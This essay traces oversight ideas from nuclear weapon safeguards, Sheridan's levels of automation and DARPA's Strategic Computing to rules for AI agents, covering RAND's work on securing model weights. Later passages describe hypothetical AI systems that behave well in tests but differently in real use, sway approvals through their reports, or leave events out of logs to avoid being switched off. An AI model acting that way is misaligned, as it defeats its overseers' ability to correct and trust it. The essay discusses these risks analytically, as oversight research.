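Engineers work around the shortage of data by breaking an accident into steps they can test. If a barrier fails one time in a thousand, two such barriers together should fail one time in a million. Elise Rowan, in a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015), points out that this holds only if the failures are independent, and that assessors may not think of every way a weapon can fail. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. The breakup pulled out the cords that started one bomb's arming sequence. The bomb's parachute then opened and set off further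 steps, including starting the battery. Several safeguards failed because of a single event. Reports published by the National Security Archive (2022) attribute the bomb's failure to explode to one switch, which was in the "safe" position.

If only detonations are counted, the Goldsboro accident was another success. Goldstein and Miller described a similar dispute in 1962. Some people took comfort from the military's "fail safe" techniques, while pessimists pointed to about 50 known weapons failures, none of which had led to a nuclear explosion. The pessimists had the stronger argument, since a near miss at least shows how many safeguards remained.

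None of this settles how much risk is acceptable. A 1957 Sandia report suggested that accidental detonations might be tolerable if they killed about as many Americans a year, on average, as natural disasters such as hurricanes. The engineer Martin Hellman explains this standard in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* without endorsing it. Applying the standard requires judging what the weapons are worth and estimating an accident rate that nobody could measure. A Sandia official quoted by the National Security Archive wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

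### RAND's wargame with autonomous weapons

In a 2018 paper on nuclear risk and AI, RAND considered AI systems that might advise leaders in a crisis. It reported that many experts feared an adversary could subvert even a very capable system by hacking it, feeding it false inputs or poisoning its training data. A permissive action link (PAL) does not protect against this, because the President might release the codes after receiving bad advice.

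For RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran a wargame about a conventional conflict in which the players had both crewed and uncrewed forces. The players could choose how autonomous their systems were, and some chose a more autonomous setting to show the other side that they were committed.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. If a drone automatically returns fire within a second, the other side's systems may respond before the leaders on the drone's side have finished discussing the first shot. The researchers also thought that machines would be worse than people at recognising signals, particularly an opponent's attempt to calm things down. For example, a captain may hold fire after noticing that a hostile ship has turned away slowly and deliberately, which a machine might miss.

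Under positive control, a bomber crew turned back unless it received an order to continue, whereas a system on an autonomous setting continues until somebody stops it. Players who chose that setting to show resolve gave up the pause for an order that had made sending bombers a safe way to show it.

RAND called its study exploratory, and one game is thin evidence. A single game can show that a path to escalation is plausible but not how often anyone would take it, and somebody had to decide how the imaginary weapons would behave. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more controlled experiment from early 2023. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI and found no observable effect on the strategies they chose. This does not contradict RAND's result, because the CSIS games tested whether people plan differently against a rival with more AI, while the trouble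 in RAND's game came from machines acting before people could plan. The RAND team recommended that planners assess the escalation risk of each new system, and each new way of using one, before a conflict begins.

### Locking up a model

RAND's best-known work on AI security is about theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) asked how a company could protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computers can run the model without its developer's safeguards and without paying to train it.

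The report lists 38 distinct ways to steal a company's AI model weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. It also sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company that co-author Dan Lahav runs, describes a range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. The researchers estimated which attackers could carry out each kind of attack, then defined five matching security levels. A company at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states when they treat the theft as a top priority. Nevo and colleagues expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

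The scale lets companies and governments describe a developer's security in common, specific terms instead of general assurances. But each level depends on expert estimates of what attackers can do, and the most capable attackers hide their abilities. This raises the same problem as in the nuclear work, because a company that has detected no theft may have good security or may have failed to notice one.

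Much of this resembles nuclear practice. Nevo and colleagues want companies to keep the weights in a few closely watched places and limit who can access them, as the armed forces do with warheads. They did not necessarily take the idea from Iklé, and it may have reached them less directly, through computer security in general. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* notes that a vast range of security technology came out of the nuclear programme.

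RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scheme for securing model weights to the techniques that make AI systems better, with 44 kinds of attack and five security levels of its own. Techniques are harder to protect than weights, which are files that a company can keep in one place. Knowledge of the techniques is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee may give one away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen in view. A rival who learns enough of them could train a similar model without stealing the weights.

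### Exercises for the day after

RAND has also rehearsed what a government might do after control of AI has failed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of exercises built around a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". They belong to a set that RAND calls "Day After Artificial General Intelligence", where artificial general intelligence means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The name recalls the "Day After" exercises that RAND ran on nuclear proliferation in the early 1990s, which suggests that at least the method came from the nuclear work.

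Participants prioritised analysing an AI or cyber incident quickly, having infrastructure that could withstand one, and having a detailed response plan before the crisis began. These priorities are sensible but rather general, and would suit a large cyberattack by people almost as well. The first is the most specific to AI, because officials cannot choose a response until they know whether they face a foreign government, a criminal using an AI system or a system that nobody is directing, and the early signs may look the same. Although an exercise can show that officials lack a plan, it cannot show that a plan would work against a system more capable than any the participants had seen.

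### People and money

RAND has documented links with the AI safety field. Jason Matheny, who became its president in 2022, had earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which did much to establish AI risk as an academic subject. He also co-authored the 2023 interim version of the report on model weights. The final version credits Matheny and Holden Karnofsky with contributing to its editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety research, and later joined the AI company Anthropic.

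Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, mostly for work on AI and biosecurity. That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics objected that a donor preoccupied with catastrophic risk was gaining influence over federal policy through a think tank known for neutrality. They argued that this would draw attention away from more immediate problems, such as discrimination by automated systems.

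RAND responds to such worries in general terms in its reports, saying that it avoids real and apparent conflicts of interest, requires disclosure, names the funders of published research and has policies to protect its researchers' independence. Disclosure lets outsiders see the ties, and anyone can read the thanks to Karnofsky. But disclosure answers only part of the criticism, because a funder can shape a field without altering any findings, by paying for some questions and not others.

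Ideas have also passed from RAND to AI safety. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from May 2026, credits its central term to the 2024 report. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, includes RAND's summary, *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*, in its readings. These documented transfers begin in 2024, with researchers encouraged by people already concerned about AI, and do not connect alignment research with the 1958 study.

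### When the thing under control can plan

Nuclear safeguards protect against accidents, enemies and the people in charge. An AI system that can plan might try to get around its safeguards, which a nuclear weapon cannot do. This difference affects some of the nuclear ideas much more than others.

The rule that silence means no applies fairly well to AI. A developer can require an AI system to get fresh approval before it moves money or changes its own software, and to stop if none comes. Bomber crews, however, had no reason to want the order to attack. An AI system with a badly chosen goal may have reason to seek approval, and it can often influence the decision through what it reports and how it describes the action. In that case, the rule needs something like corrigibility to support it.

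Locks carry over less well from nuclear weapons to AI. A warhead can deter an enemy for thirty years without anyone unlocking it, but an AI model is useful only while it is running. Good security around the weights may stop a spy and make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, but it does not prevent harm that the model causes while its owner is using it.

Developers can imitate the two-person rule by having a second AI system check the first. If both are copies of the same model, they probably share blind spots, and the chance that both fail may be close to the chance that one does. A different company's model would be a better checker, although it may have learned from much of the same text.

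Madansky's argument is stronger when applied to AI. The calculation assumed that the chance of an accident is the same in every operation, which was doubtful for bombs and is more doubtful for AI, since developers replace their models every few months. It also assumed that the weapon behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Sandia's sensors made the warhead safer by distinguishing a real launch from routine handling, but a planning system that can distinguish real use from a trial could behave well in every trial and differently in real use. Ten thousand accident-free trials would then put an upper limit on the accident rate in trials but not in real use, and running another 3 million would not change that.

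## Supervisory control and the scales of automation

A nuclear safeguard controls only whether a weapon can go off, but a person operating a robot arm remotely has to make decisions continuously. From the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied how many of these decisions a computer could take over. His group developed the idea of supervisory control and, in a 1978 report for the Office of Naval Research, a ten-level scale of automation. People who write rules for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) still drew on that scale in 2026, although a Pentagon advisory board had told the department in 2012 to abandon such levels.

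### Working with a delay

Sheridan's problem began with remote manipulators, mechanical arms that copy an operator's hand movements in places too dangerous or distant for the operator to go. Copying works well if the operator sees the result at once. But a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. A submersible without a cable receives messages by sound, which takes four seconds to travel three kilometres through water and back. An operator who keeps correcting an error that the arm has already corrected will make the arm overshoot. William Ferrell, who worked with Sheridan, found in the 1960s that operators avoided this by making a small movement, waiting to see its effect, then making another. At lunar distance, however, 50 such movements would require more than two minutes of waiting.

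In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed adding a prediction of the vehicle's movement to the operator's slow video or sonar picture. With this prediction, operators in simulations steered well under conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible.

Supervisory control instead puts a computer at the far end, where it can make quick corrections. The delay then matters only when the person gives new instructions or checks on progress. SUPERMAN, a system that T. L. Brooks was developing at MIT in the late 1970s, could take a nut off a bolt in this way. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If it met more than a set amount of resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, turned back and tried again. If the nut came away freely, the arm put it in a box.

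The operator's five tasks in such a system are to plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Planning means deciding what has to happen and in what order. To teach SUPERMAN, the operator led the arm to each position, pressed a button to record it, and set the force of the grip. The operator then monitored the work, and could intervene by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. Afterwards the operator might learn that rusty nuts need a firmer grip, and change the program. A description published by HFES, the professional society for human factors specialists, puts diagnosis before intervention, since an operator who sees the arm stop has to find out why before fixing the problem.

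Taking over from the computer was awkward even in this simple system. The operator's control stick stayed still while the computer moved the arm, so their positions differed at takeover, and SUPERMAN had to go through a special state to reconcile them. An operator's understanding of a situation can similarly become outdated while a computer is in control, but software cannot reset it.

The Navy wanted arms like these for unmanned submersibles. In a report on one of them, the Naval Ocean Systems Center said that the Office of Naval Research was sponsoring Sheridan's research on supervisory control. The same office later funded Sheridan's *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984). Military support for this research is therefore well documented, though delay was as much a problem in space as at sea.

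### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has worked out | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Helps by listing the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one | May ignore the suggestion |
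| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and does it if the person approves | Must approve |
| 6 | Selects an action, gives notice and does it unless stopped | Can veto |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports it | Finds out afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports it if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports it if it decides the person should know | May not find out |
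| 10 | Decides whether to do the job and whether to report it | Has no guaranteed part |

The most important boundary is between level 5, where the machine acts only if the operator approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the operator vetoes. If a telephone call distracts the operator at the critical moment, a level 5 machine does nothing, because silence means no, as it did for the bomber crews under positive control, while a level 6 machine goes ahead. Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 6 to a human on the loop.

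The person can veto an action at level 6, but from level 7 on can at most learn of it afterward. A prompt report may still help to prevent the next mistake. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out. Sheridan and Verplank thus treated information as part of control, as Wiener had in 1960.

Level 6 assumes that the person has plenty of time to stop the action but, like the term "on the loop", sets no minimum.

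### Four stages

A single number also does not show which part of a job the computer is doing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. On a warship, a computer might collect radar tracks and judge which are threats with hardly any help, leave the decision to fire entirely to an officer, and then aim the gun by itself. Automation would be high in every stage except selecting an action, where it would be low.

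Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose a level of automation for each stage by considering first its effects on the operator's workload, awareness and skills, and then the automation's reliability and the likely consequences of its errors. They argued that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them. An officer who now reads a list of threats instead of the radar screen has a different job and can make different mistakes.

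### How many machines can one person supervise?

Armed forces hoped that automation would let one operator control several drones, which would save staff. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. The number of machines one person can handle, which they called fan-out, is then

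fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 90 seconds between instructions, and each instruction takes 15 seconds. After instructing the first drone, the operator has time to instruct six others before returning to it. The fan-out, or number of drones one operator can control, is 90 ÷ 15 + 1 = 7.

Neglect time is easier to test than a level of automation, and designers can raise fan-out by improving either the robot or its controls. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, studied how a robot's autonomy and its interface design together determine how much time an operator has for other robots. Interaction time is harder to measure because some of it is spent thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, calculated the effort each robot took from the number of robots people actually managed.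 If each drone in the example stayed active for 105 seconds per cycle and an operator could keep only five going, each must have taken 21 seconds of attention, not 15.

The formula assumes that drones need help one at a time. In practice, two may need help at once, and the operator may not notice that a third does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting times to the calculation. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in slides for an MIT course, distinguish between waits while the operator solves a drone's problem, waits while the operator deals with other drones, and waits before the operator responds to a new situation. If these waits add 15 seconds to each interaction, the example becomes 90 ÷ 30 + 1, and the operator can handle only four drones.

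Cummings and Mitchell also tested a highly automated system that worked by exception, so the operator did not have to direct every action. Operators still took time to notice that something needed their attention, even though the automation should have removed most of the waiting. They found that this delay alone reduced capacity by 36 per cent, which would cut a capacity of seven drones to between four and five.

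Even when adjusted for waiting times, fan-out measures how many machines an operator can keep busy, not how well the operator decides. An operator could approve seven strikes in two minutes and score well. Fan-out also assumes that the machines' problems are independent. If one faulty software update or one jammer affects all seven drones, they will all need attention at once.

### When the automation fails

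*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that supervision gets harder as automation improves. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied chemical plants and other industrial processes, pointed out that designers who distrust operators automate whatever they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. The most important of these is to take over when something goes wrong.

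Operators are poorly prepared to take over from automation because skills fade without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent a year watching screens may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must respond to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

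Watching for faults is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The deepest difficulty is that the human monitor, as Bainbridge wrote, "has been given an impossible task," because the plant's owners installed the computer to make certain decisions better than people do and then asked a person to check those decisions.

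Bainbridge's remedies included letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, training them on simulators, and shutting down automatically where that is cheap and safe. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Bainbridge also suggested that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Work on scalable oversight addresses the same difficulty in supervising AI systems whose work is too fast, plentiful or difficult for people to check directly.

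*Ironies of Automation* argues from examples and laboratory findings, and does not measure how much worse people perform as automation increases. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tried to measure this by combining 18 experiments. For each, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from +1, if performance improves steadily with automation, to −1, if it steadily worsens. The average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked, and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the job by hand. Awareness of the situation also fell as automation increased, with a correlation of −0.29. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

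The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments comparing systems that only analyse information with systems that also choose an action. The correlations were +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests that people who may have to take over should keep choosing actions themselves. However, only two of the six experiments measured recovery from a breakdown, so the −0.90 figure is much less reliable than it looks.

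A single trend can also hide differences between functions. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people on a simulated control task. Automating the execution of decisions helped most in normal conditions, but people recovered worse from failures when they no longer carried out the actions themselves. In the meta-analysis, this experiment shows almost no correlation between automation and recovery, because the harm depended on which function the computer had taken over and did not increase steadily with the level of automation.

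Another problem is that most of these experiments tested students. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone else, and that those four showed no consistent pattern. Air traffic controllers, for instance, performed about the same at every level. Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the theory with expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). More automation did not make the operators worse at handling failures, and their awareness improved on the measure the experiment used.

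Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study had not tested a failure of the automation. A valve stuck, but the computerised procedures that helped operators deal with it kept working, and they saw no reason why more help would make people worse at handling a stuck valve. They added that there were only eight crews in each condition, and that operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). The objection about the valve seems right, since the theory concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. But rejecting the simulator study does not show that results from students apply to experts. The trade-off has good support for novices on laboratory tasks but remains unsettled for professionals, including the military operators for whom it matters most.

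### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

By 2012 the armed services were using levels of autonomy as roadmaps for developing unmanned vehicles. A roadmap might call for a drone to move from level 4 to level 6 by a certain year. The Defense Science Board reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and recommended abandoning the levels.

The board objected that a vehicle does not have a single level of automation. A drone may hold its course by itself while one person studies the video and another decides whether to strike, and the division of work changes between take-off, search and landing. Higher levels also do not necessarily require more advanced technology. A drone that flies home when it loses its radio link acts without anyone's approval, but the software is fairly simple. Software that suggests a good plan for a whole mission is only at level 3, but it is much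 harder to build.

The board also thought that levels made designers concentrate on the computer rather than on how it would work with its operators. The resulting systems handled expected situations and left people to deal with the rest, so the services needed extra staff for machines that should have saved labour. The board connected such brittle designs with deaths from friendly fire, citing research on the Patriot missile system. It did not blame Sheridan. It said his scale offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but others had treated the levels as stages to advance through.

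The board proposed replacing levels with a framework that looks at each design from three angles. The first is who uses the automation, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of a mission. The second is how the division of work changes during the mission. The third is what the designers give up, for example when a plan that is optimal in expected conditions adapts badly to surprises. The framework had some effect on official thinking, since *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing, repeated it three years later.

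Other practitioners have had similar trouble with levels. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation report on airlines that began with strict levels of automation and later dropped them, because pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids on and off in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did.

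Defenders of the scales can answer some of the criticism. The four-stage model already assigns different levels to different functions, so it does not assume that a vehicle has a single level. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that designers can simplify or elaborate the model as needed. Jamieson and Skraaning report that David Kaber, who had run some of the original experiments, acknowledged that the evidence was inconsistent but considered levels handy and the best guidance available. They thought that a model that predicted poorly could not be very handy, and that the lack of a replacement was no reason to keep it.

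The board made a good case against using levels as development goals, though it did not compare projects that used them with projects that did not. Its framework, which it offered only as a starting point, cannot replace the scale for every purpose. For example, an officer can learn whether a missile will launch if nobody responds by checking whether the system is at level 5 or level 6. The scale works well for describing one function at one moment, which is how the board thought Sheridan had meant it to be used.

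Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, objects instead that a single scale treats more automation as less human control. Shneiderman would measure the two separately and aim for high levels of both. A modern camera, for example, focuses and sets the exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can override either setting. Having both is harder when a machine must act faster than anyone can respond, as the Phalanx does.

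### From cars to AI agents

The best-known scale today is SAE J3016, which the engineering society SAE International first issued in 2014 for road vehicles. It runs from level 0, where the driver does all the driving, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car signals, which is close to the job Bainbridge thought people could not do well. At level 4 the car does not need a driver to take over while it stays within the conditions its makers designed it for.

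Jamieson and Skraaning note that the standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both affect how a car moves. They regard the standard as a simplification that its stakeholders agreed on, and doubt whether it will guide designers and regulators well. The standard resembles Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the resemblance does not show that it was based on that scale.

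The driving levels did influence a proposal for AI. In "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, 2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind hoped their scheme would be useful in the way the driving levels had been. They rated AI systems by capability and added a separate scale of autonomy, on which AI serves as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, Morris and colleagues suggest that higher levels of autonomy become possible as capabilities advance.

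*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, instead names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that gives advice when a person asks for it, but Feng and colleagues use it for a person whom the agent asks for advice while it leads the work. The person has much less control in the second case.

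The approver also has less power than the name suggests. On Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, the person approves every action. Feng's agent asks only when it fails, reaches a high-risk situation or meets a condition the user has set. If an agent that handles a company's purchases wrongly treats a contract as routine, nobody gets the chance to refuse it. The arrangement therefore partly resembles level 9, where the computer decides what the person should know. Feng and colleagues also ask how to prevent meaningless approvals, a problem similar to that of Bainbridge's operators, who wrote down numbers without noticing them.

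Two proposals from July 2026 explicitly draw on the older research. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, on AI systems that write, attack and defend software, adapts its five levels from the last two stages of the 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues. It sets a maximum level for each kind of action at each phase of a project, so an agent might scan for flaws freely but need approval to change a live system. It also sets conditions for human operators, and says that one who cannot meet them "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces its subject from Sheridan and Verplank through that model and the driving levels to "Levels of AGI", then adopts Feng's five levels and requires stricter governance at higher levels.

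These citations show that ideas from Navy-funded research passed into rules for AI agents. The ideas spread mainly through human factors research and reached people who manage AI risk in companies. The citations do not show that the researchers who developed alignment theory used the scales.

A company that adopts such a scale may let its agents do more simply because they can. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a proposal from a large company, tries to prevent this by giving each agent one level for what it can do and another for what it is allowed to do. The capability level informs the permission level but does not determine it, so an agent that could run a payroll by itself might have permission only to draft the payments. The arrangement depends on the agent staying within its permission.

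At the highest level of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user can only read the agent's logs and press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues ask what should happen after the user presses it, which matters in practice if the agent has sent only half of a set of payments. The level also doesn't show whether the agent is corrigible, since an agent at that level might accept being switched off or might leave something out of the logs to prevent it.

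## DARPA's Strategic Computing programme and the dispute over software that cannot be tested

Sheridan's robot arm could take a nut off a bolt because an operator had shown it where the nut was. In 1983 DARPA set out to build machines that could handle situations nobody had described to them in advance. Its Strategic Computing programme was a ten-year, billion-dollar effort, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology. That same year, President Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles. His plan led to a dispute about whether anyone could trust software that would first face real conditions in a nuclear war.

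### Three applications

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to pay for better chips, computers and AI software and let the uses emerge later. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Congress would fund that. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that Cooper therefore built the proposal around three military applications that politicians could picture.

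Two of the three applications mainly advised people. The Pilot's Associate, for the Air Force, would monitor the aircraft, assess threats and revise the mission plan while the pilot stayed in command. The Navy's battle management software would recommend responses to threats against a group of ships and help headquarters decide where to send the fleet. Most of this work falls around level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer suggests an option and the person may ignore it. The Autonomous Land Vehicle, for the Army, had to plan and drive a route and avoid obstacles by itself. It was far more autonomous than the other two, but only in driving, since it was an unarmed research vehicle. DARPA imagined sending a successor across a minefield on reconnaissance.

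The advisory systems relied on expert systems, which apply rules of thumb taken from human specialists. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version of the Pilot's Associate in a flight simulation. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares, but it took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight. DARPA had expected this and was counting on faster computers. Computers became fast enough, but the Air Force never received a finished system.

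To test the Navy's software, engineers ran it in a room near Pacific Fleet headquarters and fed it the same data the headquarters received. The room had no connection to real operations, so a mistake would do no harm, and officers could compare the software's advice with what actually happened.

### Following a road

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the land vehicle, an eight-wheeled box about three metres high, and tested it near Denver. A video camera recorded the road ahead, and software found the road's edges and calculated its centre line. A second program compared this line with earlier ones. The vehicle steered along the line if it was plausible and otherwise drove briefly on stored data. In May 1985 it covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace, and the camera guided it for 870 of those metres.

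*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, reports that computer vision proved much harder than anyone had expected. Shadows, dirt on the road and the glitter of polished pebbles under a low autumn sun all confused the software. One road-following method assumed that the ground was flat, and its replacement could handle hills but not bends.

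The vehicle improved nonetheless. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country on a route it had chosen from a digital map, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks. That November it reached 20 kilometres per hour on the road and averaged 14. It also steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 kilometres per hour.

The day after the November demonstration, DARPA officials and outside researchers met to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University praised the engineers but called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA wanted general progress in machine vision, but the engineers had to pass a public demonstration every few months, so they chose whatever would work on the test road. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance software worked only on roads and could not be tried in a car park.

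DARPA ended the vehicle's development that autumn and cancelled the project in April 1988. The first phase had cost over $13 million, and the Army showed little interest. One officer misunderstood the purpose of a research vehicle and complained that it would be an easy target because it was large, slow and white. Carnegie Mellon continued to work on its own vehicles, one of which later reached 62 miles (100 kilometres) per hour on a highway using neural networks, a technique that Strategic Computing had discounted.

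The wider programme had faded away by 1993, as DARPA turned to high-performance computing. Roland and Shiman credit it with significant technical successes but not with machine intelligence, its stated goal. One of the successes was the land vehicle, which the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) describes as the next major advance in outdoor autonomous mobility.

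Martin Marietta's engineers could find their mistakes by driving the vehicle, and missile defence had no equivalent test. They ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. When a new mechanism for turning the camera made the vehicle weave until it left the road, they corrected the software and tried again.

### Why Parnas resigned

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars", was separate from Strategic Computing. Its planners wanted satellites and ground-based rockets to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The system would have a few minutes to hit a missile while its engines burned. The missile would then release about ten warheads and perhaps many decoys, which would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The final chance to stop a warhead, as it re-entered the atmosphere, might last 40 seconds. Software would have to track all these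 objects, pick out the warheads, assign weapons to them and check which had been destroyed.

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, was one of nine scientists asked to advise on the antimissile software, according to Mohr (1985) in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. The panel paid $1,000 a day, as Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI*. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not object to weapons research. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays.

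Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that programmers could not specify in advance what the software had to do. They would need to know how Soviet warheads and decoys moved and how they appeared to sensors, and the Soviet Union could change both on the day of an attack. They also could not test the system under realistic conditions, and nobody had ever put a large software system into service without such tests. Parnas thought that software became reliable only through repairs made while it was in use. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter to fix faults, and he had heard of debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A nuclear attack would be over before anyone could make such repairs.

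Testing matters more for software than for most other engineering products. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will almost certainly hold 15, because small changes in load cause small changes in the structure. A program that handles 10 targets and 20 targets may still fail at 15 if that number triggers a faulty instruction. Engineers can test a simple digital device in every possible state, but a large program has far too many states to test them all.

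Parnas did not expect AI to help. Programmers built expert systems by adding a rule whenever they found a case that the existing rules did not cover, so nobody could predict when such a program would fail. The systems also needed human experts to copy, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

He concluded that the software might conceivably work, but that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". This was a serious objection to Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", because a country could hardly give up its other protection for a defence it had no good reason to rely on.

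### The Eastport reply

The rest of the panel reported that December in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). They agreed with Parnas that the software would contain errors, that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, and that neither AI nor mathematical proof would be enough. But they thought a different design would make the software manageable.

Contractors had proposed closely coordinated systems, based on an earlier study in which every weapon had all the information it might need. The Eastport group preferred small "battle groups" of satellites that could find and attack targets largely by themselves. Two weapons might then fire at the same missile, but preliminary simulations suggested that this would waste only about 20 per cent more shots than perfect coordination. Commanders would still choose which groups to arm and authorise each to fire, but their authorisation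 would cover a period of shooting rather than each shot, as with a ship's gun on automatic.

The main benefit was in testing. If the groups are independent, engineers can test each one separately and infer that the whole defence will work. The panel pointed out that the United States already relied on this reasoning for its missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect about four-fifths of the force to hit theirs, because a fault in one missile does not normally cause a fault in another.

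As with the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, that inference holds only if the failures are independent. If each of 100 groups has an independent one in ten chance of failing, about ten will fail, but if they all run software with the same possible flaw, there could be a one in ten chance of losing all 100 at once. The panel suggested buying different hardware and software from different suppliers. That would help with ordinary programming errors, but much less with a wrong assumption about Soviet decoys, because every supplier would probably work from the same intelligence.

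Testing one group also requires realistic targets. Engineers could launch dummy warheads at it, but they would have to design the decoys themselves, and an enemy would have good reason to build different ones. And the panel admitted that some coordination was worth keeping. For example, the system should stop too many warheads from converging on one area while they coasted through space. That function would be hard to test directly, so engineers would have to rely on simulations.

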